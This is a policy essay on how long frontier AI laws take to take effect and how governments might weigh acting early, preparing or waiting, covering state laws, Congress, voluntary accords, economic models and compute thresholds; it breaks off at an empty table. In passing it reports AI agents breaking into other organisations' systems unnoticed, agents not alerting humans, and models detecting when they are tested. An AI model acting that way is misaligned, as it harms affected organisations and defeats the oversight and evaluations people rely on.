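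AI progress during past lead times fits the fast end of the range better. When Wiener introduced SB 53, the leading model that METR had measured was o1, with a time horizon of 40 minutes. By the time the law took effect, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, about seven times as long. During the RAISE Act's lead time, the best time horizon has grown from one hour to about 40 hours. If Hochul had kept the original 90-day start, the act would have taken effect when the best models had horizons of about 12 hours.

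A signed law still needs standards and guidance. EU legislators had expected the standards to be ready by August 2026, but they were not. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish further guidance on applying the high-risk rules to AI in regulated products.

Staff are also scarce. In the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, the European Union called on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent experts, subject to the budget. The office had already been responsible for general-purpose models for almost a year. The supply of auditors may be a problem too. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that the "nascent industry" could grow. The final law does not require audits. Illinois expects to have enough qualified auditors by 2028, and it bars auditors who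 have a financial interest in the company they audit.

The remaining work is enforcement. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later. In Illinois, the first annual audits could run well into 2028, and the state's first report on the incidents it has reviewed is due by January 2029.

However, growth over the lead time can make the problem look worse than it is. Companies often start complying before they have to, and New York's legislators noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A delay in making frameworks compulsory therefore matters little, except for companies that would not otherwise publish one. Delay matters more for audits, which few companies would buy in the same form without a law. Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A requirement that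 a person can overrule hiring software is as useful for a 2028 model as for a 2024 one, but a list of tests for dangerous abilities may be obsolete before anyone has to run them.

### Congress

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Much of its effort had gone into deciding whether states could pass their own. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

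Presidents can act much faster than Congress, but a later president can undo their orders just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require, within 90 days, reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so the requirement lasted about a year.

On 11 December 2025, Trump also issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a task force to sue states, which has to win in court because a president cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed the next summer.

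Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, argues for overriding state AI laws. He says that a few states are in effect governing AI for 300 million Americans who did not elect their legislators, and that fixed definitions and thresholds will become outdated as AI changes. He wants a federal body to collect evidence before Congress writes detailed rules. But the state laws already produce such evidence, because they require companies to report incidents. Overriding them would do the most harm if Congress then passed nothing in their place, which Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies fears, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

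New York and Illinois law both let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois accepts a federal replacement only if it also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore set a single national standard without first settling whether states may regulate.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that, according to the Associated Press, asked Congress to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those aims deals with cyberattacks by AI or losing control of a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a comprehensive proposal in 2026, but WYSO reports that party leaders showed little interest. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to let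 companies regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium on AI development would give up America's lead over China.

The prospects for federal legislation improve somewhat in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have required. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential".

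Yet lawmakers still disagree about state laws and have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law on reporting or child protection looks much more likely than one that lets an agency block a release.

If Congress took nine months to pass an AI bill, as California did in 2025, and gave companies a year to prepare, as New York did, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in October 2028. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 38-fold in those 21 months.

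### What companies can agree to sooner

Companies can move faster because they need nobody's vote. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. That was ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

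1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator does the same from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

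On paper, the accord goes further than California's law, and it asks for external audits 15 months before Illinois will require them. But it creates no legal duty, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police one another, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Competitors have some reason to expose each other's failures, but they can rarely see inside one another's laboratories.

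Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) adds that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. The accord does not cover developers that did not sign, including Amazon, which released its open-weight model Ergo nine weeks later.

State law can give such promises some force. New York and Illinois will be able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that writes the accord's four layers into its framework is legally bound to follow them. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

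A company can also slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

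The delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks without a large training run. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 27% in six weeks but less than 2% in three days. The estimate does not include what Anthropic gains from the extra security work, which was the purpose of the delay.

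Some campaigners want a much longer pause. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that halting all frontier development would give Congress time to write good laws. To cover a 21-month lead time, a halt would have to delay dangerous capabilities for more than 200 times as long as the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's delay to set them back. Competing companies are unlikely to stop for that long unless a law makes them, and that law would have a lead time too.

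## Decide whether to regulate now, prepare or wait

When a law needs 21 months to take effect, legislators who wait for proof that it is needed leave people unprotected in the meantime. But if they start earlier, they know less about the risks and are more likely to write a bad rule.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its harmful effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

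Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the effects are clear, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

AI has the same two features. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a new technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products and use it widely. By then, people may already depend on it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) observes that people quickly make new tools part of daily life and expect better ones. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, an AI tool already reviews most code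 changes, so a rule against it would disrupt much of the company's work.

Collingridge thought that nobody could predict a young technology's consequences, so better forecasting could not solve the problem. He also rejected attempts to calculate expected gains from guessed probabilities. He preferred decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and can be undone without much trouble. Genus and Stirling point to other remedies he proposed that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open and making a system less sensitive to error.

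Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without a forecast. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution they did not expect. Croy concludes that what we know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. This is true of frontier AI, since AISI foresaw that models would get better at hacking but underestimated how fast. That is enough to make a rough calculation worthwhile, though Collingridge would have disagreed.

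### What waiting is worth

Economists have a theory of when to delay a decision that is hard to undo. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back, so it may gain by waiting to see whether demand holds up. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The International Center for Law & Economics applies this theory to AI. It argues that the costs of regulation may be irreversible, so it recommends using existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence accumulates.

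Harm can be irreversible too, and that favours acting sooner. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, put both effects into one model of pollution. In the model, the cost of a unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. A government that has to sink money into a policy should wait until that cost exceeds the ordinary break-even level by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where

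γ = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate, α is the expected yearly growth in the cost of pollution, and σ is how much that cost fluctuates. If r is 4%, α is zero and σ is 20%, then γ is 2 and the factor is 2, which matches McDonald and Siegel's result. If σ is 40% instead, the factor is about 3.7, so greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer.

Permanent damage lowers the break-even level itself, which is proportional to r + δ − α, where δ is the share of the pollution that disappears each year. With the same r and α, the break-even level for pollution that never fades is half the level for pollution that fades by 4% a year, which cancels the doubling from uncertainty.

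An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is AI's closest equivalent to pollution that never fades, because nobody can recall the copies. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for open-weight models. But Lawfare warns that misguided early rules can also have irreversible effects, such as entrenching the companies best able to comply.

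### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a case closer to AI. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. Every quiet year makes a disaster seem less likely. Some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back if the disaster comes. Adoption pays in a given sector if

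extra output now > chance of disaster per year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of the loss that would follow

Their example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average if it comes. Half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%. If the old technology grows 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows 3.8%. Their formula implies that after 30 years, 29% of sectors should have adopted the new technology if it grows 2.6% a year, and 14% if it grows 3.8%.

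The result is surprising because faster growth makes a technology more valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the version they published in 2024, they state that the result holds only if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The argument would fail if better models mainly made fewer mistakes.

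Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The ideal remedy would be a tax set separately for each sector, but a government may not know enough to set one. It could instead temporarily bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors and leave the others free to adopt it.

Society in this model learns simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, and the harm, if it is real, costs 4 units in each. Without any learning, adoption pays only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But a government that allows full adoption in the first period will know the truth by the second, and can then stop. If it values the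 second period at 90% of the first, its expected gain is

1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

where μ is the chance that the harm is real. This is positive up to a μ of about 39%, so even a pessimist might allow adoption in order to learn. (Gans's January 2024 draft gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.) If nobody can reverse adoption, immediate full adoption is best only when μ is below about 15%.

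The right approach depends on the harm. AISI learned about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability by testing it in a simulated network, so testing before release can reveal that kind of danger. Laboratory tests can't show how chatbots affect schools or the job market over several years. This favours adopting testing rules early for dangerous abilities and waiting longer to regulate ordinary uses, provided a government can still change course.

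### A worked decision

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A government can write a rule now, or wait until the danger is plain. Waiting leaves a gap, as long as the lead time, in which the harm could arrive before any rule is in force. The early rule costs 10 units more, because legislators know less and companies comply for longer. If the harm comes in the gap, it costs 100 units without a rule and 50 with one. Acting early pays if

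chance of the harm arriving in the gap × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > extra cost

With these numbers, the chance has to exceed 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20%. The table shows how that threshold changes with the rule's cost and effectiveness.

| Extra cost of acting early | Rule prevents 25% of the harm | Rule prevents 50% | Rule prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 20% | 10% | 7% |
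| 10 units | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 20 units | 80% | 40% | 27% |

Forecasts of AI progress affect this decision by changing the estimated chance of harm. Suppose the early rule is worthwhile if the chance of harm in the gap before a later rule is at least 20%, and only a markedly stronger model could cause that harm. Someone who puts the chance of such a model arriving in the gap at 80% would favour the early rule if they thought the model at least 25% likely to cause the harm (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). Someone who expects a slowdown and puts the chance of a stronger model at 30% would need to think it about 67% likely to cause the harm.

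An early rule may also target the wrong danger. If there is an even chance that it will be useless, it prevents 25% of the harm on average, and the threshold doubles to 40%. The threshold also rises to 40% if legislators, like McDonald and Siegel's cautious investors, require benefits of twice the cost. Making both adjustments may count the same doubt twice, because the 10 units already include part of the cost of acting with less knowledge.

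The size of the harm matters most. If the harm is 1,000 units, the threshold falls from 20% to 2%. Two people who agree on every forecast of AI progress can therefore still disagree about policy because one fears a worse disaster.

A government can also prepare by hiring experts, collecting information and passing the necessary powers. Suppose it can do this for 2 units, and that a rule then takes effect in a third of the usual time once the danger becomes plain. If the harm is equally likely to arrive at any point in the gap, preparing secures two-thirds of the early rule's benefit. The table gives the expected gain over waiting.

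| Chance of the harm arriving in the gap | Act early | Prepare | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −7.5 | −0.3 | Wait |
| 20% | 0 | 4.7 | Prepare |
| 40% | 10 | 11.3 | Prepare |
| 60% | 20 | 18 | Act early |

Preparing is best when the chance is between 6% and 48%, but this range depends on how much time preparation saves. If preparation shortens the gap by only a third, the range narrows to between 12% and 24%.

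### Wait and rely on existing law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports what he calls permissionless innovation. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier. He cites bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether these reminders work, and they may teach users to ignore more important notices. He wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund the collection of evidence on whether they work.

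The White House takes a similar view. Its AI Action Plan, quoted by the Cato Institute, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises the administration's March framework for building on existing legal doctrines and targeting harms instead of speculative risks, but finds it short on detail. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

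Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is an unusually credible supporter of this position because OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems. He said that the law on cyberattacks already works well and that governments mainly need to enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). In a separate paper, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies liable after a harm works better than restricting them in advance.

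Liability, though, works only if someone discovers the harm, and two of the three organisations whose systems Claude models entered noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A company also cannot pay for damage larger than its assets. Hacking laws generally punish intentional acts, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent does something nobody asked it to do. Thierer's own test allows rules when a threat is concrete and near. After the break-ins of 2026, cyberattacks by frontier models come much closer to meeting that test than they did a year earlier.

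Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reported that, after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, the administration ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and it reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations, and cites two legal scholars who consider such presidential regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. Waiting to pass a law can therefore leave officials to improvise rules when a danger appears.

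### Build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, recommend strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb misuse and accidents, for example by patching software faster, reporting incidents and protecting researchers who find flaws. These measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and most also work against criminals who use no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that rules to keep powerful AI in a few hands would reduce competition and leave everyone exposed to the failures of a few companies. Genus and Stirling describe a related argument by Collingridge, that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one built from a few very large ones.

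Better defences weaken the case for an early rule but don't remove it. In the worked example, if defences cut the harm from 100 units to 60, the threshold for acting early rises from 20% to 33%.

But open-weight models may catch up in hacking before organisations have installed the fixes. Resilience might therefore work better alongside a rule that delays the release of the most dangerous abilities. Cyberattacks are also an easy case for resilience, because programmers can repair the flaws that attackers use. Stopping an epidemic that someone started with a model's help would be much harder.

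### Prepare powers for later use

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid detailed rules for now but spend heavily on preparing to write them. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form its risks will take, and that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee it. If so, a government that starts building that capacity only when the danger is obvious would be too late to respond well.

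They propose reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, government testing, and rules that take effect only if a specified condition is met. Some of this would take very little work. By their account, an abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The strategy partly answers Thierer. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, citing the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But they argue that his position holds only if the danger from AI stays below the harm he fears from regulation. Hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI acquires comparable military importance, governments will step in, and an unprepared government is more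 likely to overreact or make mistakes.

They also reject the strict precautionary principle, which would ban a technology until its developer proves it safe, because such a ban would ignore the catastrophes that AI might prevent, such as a pandemic. They consider reporting and audits more politically realistic than strict licensing, and recommend them even to people who want stronger measures.

Their case for spending is weaker than their case for preparing. They say that even if a measure has only a 5% chance of doing any good, the possible benefit justifies the money a thousand times over. Almost any safety programme could be justified this way, so the argument doesn't help a government choose among them. They concede that preparation also has a political drawback, because it gives unelected officials more power over an important technology. They suggest limiting that power and having Congress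 and the White House supervise it.

Preparation also protects nobody until a government uses its new powers. Winter and Bullock say a substantive response may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. They published this in April 2026, about three months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A reader who counts that incident as a dire risk could accept their argument and still think preparation alone is no longer enough.

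### Transparency first, binding rules now

Amodei reached a similar view for different reasons. He cites the Collingridge dilemma and adds that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. This reasoning led him to support transparency laws early on. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules and thought that even the policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

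Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. Under Anthropic's proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable danger. Safeguards would prevent officials from using this power arbitrarily or to favour political friends. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei says stricter measures may become necessary, but warns against adopting them before the dangers are clear.

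Limiting the rules to four areas makes them less likely to miss their target, which lowers the threshold for acting in the worked example. The weakness is the tests, because recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Government approval based on these tests might therefore reassure the public more than it should. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory government vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

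A power to block releases would also not have prevented the incident at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that was mainly responsible. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly closes that gap. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026). Amodei also called on companies in democracies to agree on safety standards, and on their governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, as Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) reported. The promises of access are voluntary, so a company could withdraw it when it mattered most.

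### Halt frontier development

Senator Bernie Sanders replied to Amodei that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or can destroy or disempower humanity. It would also prohibit the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) adds that the bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

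*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) bases its case for a pause on the OpenAI incident, in which it says none of the more than 1,000 agents involved told a human. If such agents were far more capable and escaped for good, no later law could undo the mistake. *'Hit the Brakes': Anthropic CEO's Push to 'Pace' AI Development* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants a narrower pause, on AI that improves itself, along with criminal and civil liability. The group Irreplaceable wants a halt to give Congress more time.

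In the worked example, a halt costs 1,000 units and prevents 90% of the harm. If the harm would be 100 units, a halt is never worth its cost, however likely the harm. If it would be 10,000 units, a halt is worth its cost when the chance of that harm exceeds about 11%. So the case for a halt depends on believing that AI could do far more damage than an ordinary cyberattack, and that the danger is close. Someone who shares Ege Erdil's 20% estimate for AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 would reach 11% only if they also thought such AI more likely than not to cause a disaster.

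R Street's Thierer and Thielman think a pause would cost far too much, citing a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. They also say the pause contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI companies' returns. That objection is weaker, because companies could go on selling the models they already have. A more serious problem is that research would continue abroad. Sanders has urged Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty, but Trump says his administration will not hinder the industry. The halt would therefore have to start in one country, where it would slow the companies the government can inspect and let the others catch up.

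### Harms that do not depend on the forecast

Some people want AI laws however fast the technology advances. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has long argued that AI companies already have too much power over workers, consumers and public services. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress never passed rules for the data, cloud computing and online services that AI depends on, which allowed concentrated markets, secrecy and corporate surveillance to grow. They call this "regulatory debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers must later repair. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but want a new expert agency that would also protect competition and personal data.

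If a harm is already happening, its chance in the worked example is 100%. An early rule costing 10 units is then worthwhile if it prevents more than a tenth of a 100-unit harm. A forecast that AI progress will stall doesn't weaken this argument.

But the argument supports different laws from those in the dispute over frontier models. A privacy law would do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company, and testing models for hacking ability would do nothing to limit surveillance. Someone can support both kinds of law, but they compete for legislators' time. Creating one agency for everything would also require Congress to pass a single large bill, and the history of the EU AI Act suggests that would be slow. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that some existing rules need loosening, such as aviation rules that assume a human pilot.

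### How much evidence to ask for

The positions also differ over how much proof a government needs before acting. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that scientific evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) warned that setting the standard of proof too high leads governments to neglect real risks. It compared such standards to the demands for more research that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation.

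Both groups favour rules that produce evidence, such as reporting duties and access for outside researchers, and Frazier's call for data collection is consistent with this. They disagree mostly about what to do when evidence is missing because companies control it. METR's reviewers, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring once they had seen examples that the company withheld from the public. In such a case, the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to the size of the risk. A lack of evidence is a better reason to wait when independent researchers have had full access and found nothing.

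The standard of proof should also depend on the rule. A reporting duty that takes each company a few hours a year needs little evidence, because a mistake would do little harm. A halt needs much more evidence. Evidence that a model can attack weakly defended networks supports testing for that ability, but it does not show that the next model could escape human control.

### Whether developers want rules to protect their market

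Several of the people asking for regulation run companies that it would cover. According to Townhall, Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, says Anthropic and OpenAI support rules that would be too burdensome for smaller companies and would entrench the two as a duopoly. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony to Congress. Frazier thinks Amodei deserves a hearing, but notes that his company's rising value may influence his views.

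Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year regardless of size, it takes half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million and 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Amodei presents the $500 million revenue threshold in state laws as protection for small companies. Frazier reports that startups dispute that it frees them from the burden, so the effect on small companies needs measuring.

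Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive has expressed concern about government overreach, earns more when companies buy more chips. Hugging Face depends on developers sharing open models, which strict release rules might discourage. Dismissing everyone who stands to gain from their own argument would therefore exclude almost everyone who knows the industry well.

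A more useful test is whom a particular rule would burden. Requirements for incident reports and outside evaluators would fall mostly on the largest developers themselves. A power to block releases would weigh more on companies that publish open-weight models, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it and so would face the strictest scrutiny before release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from that difference. But the inability to recall a model is just as valid a reason for stricter scrutiny when a competitor points it out.

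## Choose triggers that do not go out of date

The burden of a rule also depends on its trigger, the measurable condition that brings a model or company under the rule. Most frontier AI laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate before starting a run, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, observes that imperfect proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and explain. But it gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

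### How a compute threshold ages

As budgets grow, a compute threshold that once covered only the largest models starts to cover ordinary ones. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so if the largest run is at the threshold today, the largest in two years will be 25 times that size. Reaching the threshold also gets cheaper, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million now will cost about $59 million in two years.

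*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. The count has probably grown more slowly so far. The paper forecast about seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 11. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that Epoch AI tracked only three in May 2026, plus around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about 18 above the EU's threshold, but an earlier Epoch count found 24 by the end of 2024, so the two counts must use different criteria. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot say exactly which models a threshold covers.

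Better methods have the opposite effect. Each year a developer needs less compute to build a model with a given ability, until a model as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind slips below the line. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in

1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table adds a slower case. The table's last column uses 21 months, the lead time of the hypothetical federal law that Congress might start work on in January 2027.

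| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Compute needed in 21 months for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 60× | 7 months | 7.7 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed to train a model with given abilities falls by a factor of 10 each year, a federal threshold of 10^26 operations meant to catch models with today's frontier abilities would be more than 50 times too high on the day it took effect. The EU's lower threshold would also miss those models.

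These rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it often saves less in small runs. The erosion therefore slows as developers reach an ability with smaller runs. At Forethought's two rates, the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold in 1.9 years if training runs keep growing (a 3.3-fold fall each year) and in 3.6 years if they stay small (a 1.9-fold fall each year).

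But a regulator should not rely fully on the slower figure, because it covers only pretraining, and a small developer can distil a large company's model instead of rediscovering its abilities. Scher's median estimate is that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 a year, or tenfold in about ten months. A threshold meant to catch copies of today's best models has to allow for something closer to that rate.

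According to *The Closing Window*, as compute needs fall, governments must lower the threshold, and developers can eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Rules based on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. If such a chip can do 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would have to fall to that level. This would take about nine and a half years if compute needs fall threefold each year, and four and a half if they fall tenfold. It would take longer if efficiency gains are smaller at small scale.

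### Why reasoning models weaken these rules

A compute threshold works best when bigger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this suited regulators because scaling laws let them roughly predict what a run would produce, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. Reasoning models made both assumptions less reliable, because they get much of their ability from post-training and from extra computing while they answer.

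Some laws now count post-training compute, including California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would count it too. This closes only part of the gap. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and post-trains it with 1% as much, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25, still under the American threshold of 10^26, even though the post-training may have turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Epoch's May list of models above 10^26 included GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, so if the list is right, a threshold at that level covered the weaker of the two.

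Thresholds based on training compute miss gains made at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that some techniques reach frontier abilities without any additional training compute. One is to run a model many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a computer can check the answers, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 89% of the time. Limits on inference compute would also go out of date, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a strong answer. Fine-tuning is another loophole in training compute thresholds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

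Caputo also doubts that the EU's other triggers will make up for this. The Commission can designate a model below the AI Act's compute threshold if it has "high impact capabilities". But the Commission has few staff and first has to know which models to look at, so he expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's text implies. He adds that the Act covers "models", while much of the risk may come from agents that companies build around them.

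His essay assumed that pretraining might be hitting a wall, and OpenAI's progress in 2026 counts against that. Bigger runs still produce stronger models, so training compute is still informative. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that developers can also raise a model's abilities in ways that barely show up in a compute total, and GPT-5 supports that claim.

### Comparing the alternatives

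The table compares training compute with three other triggers.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | How a company could game it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
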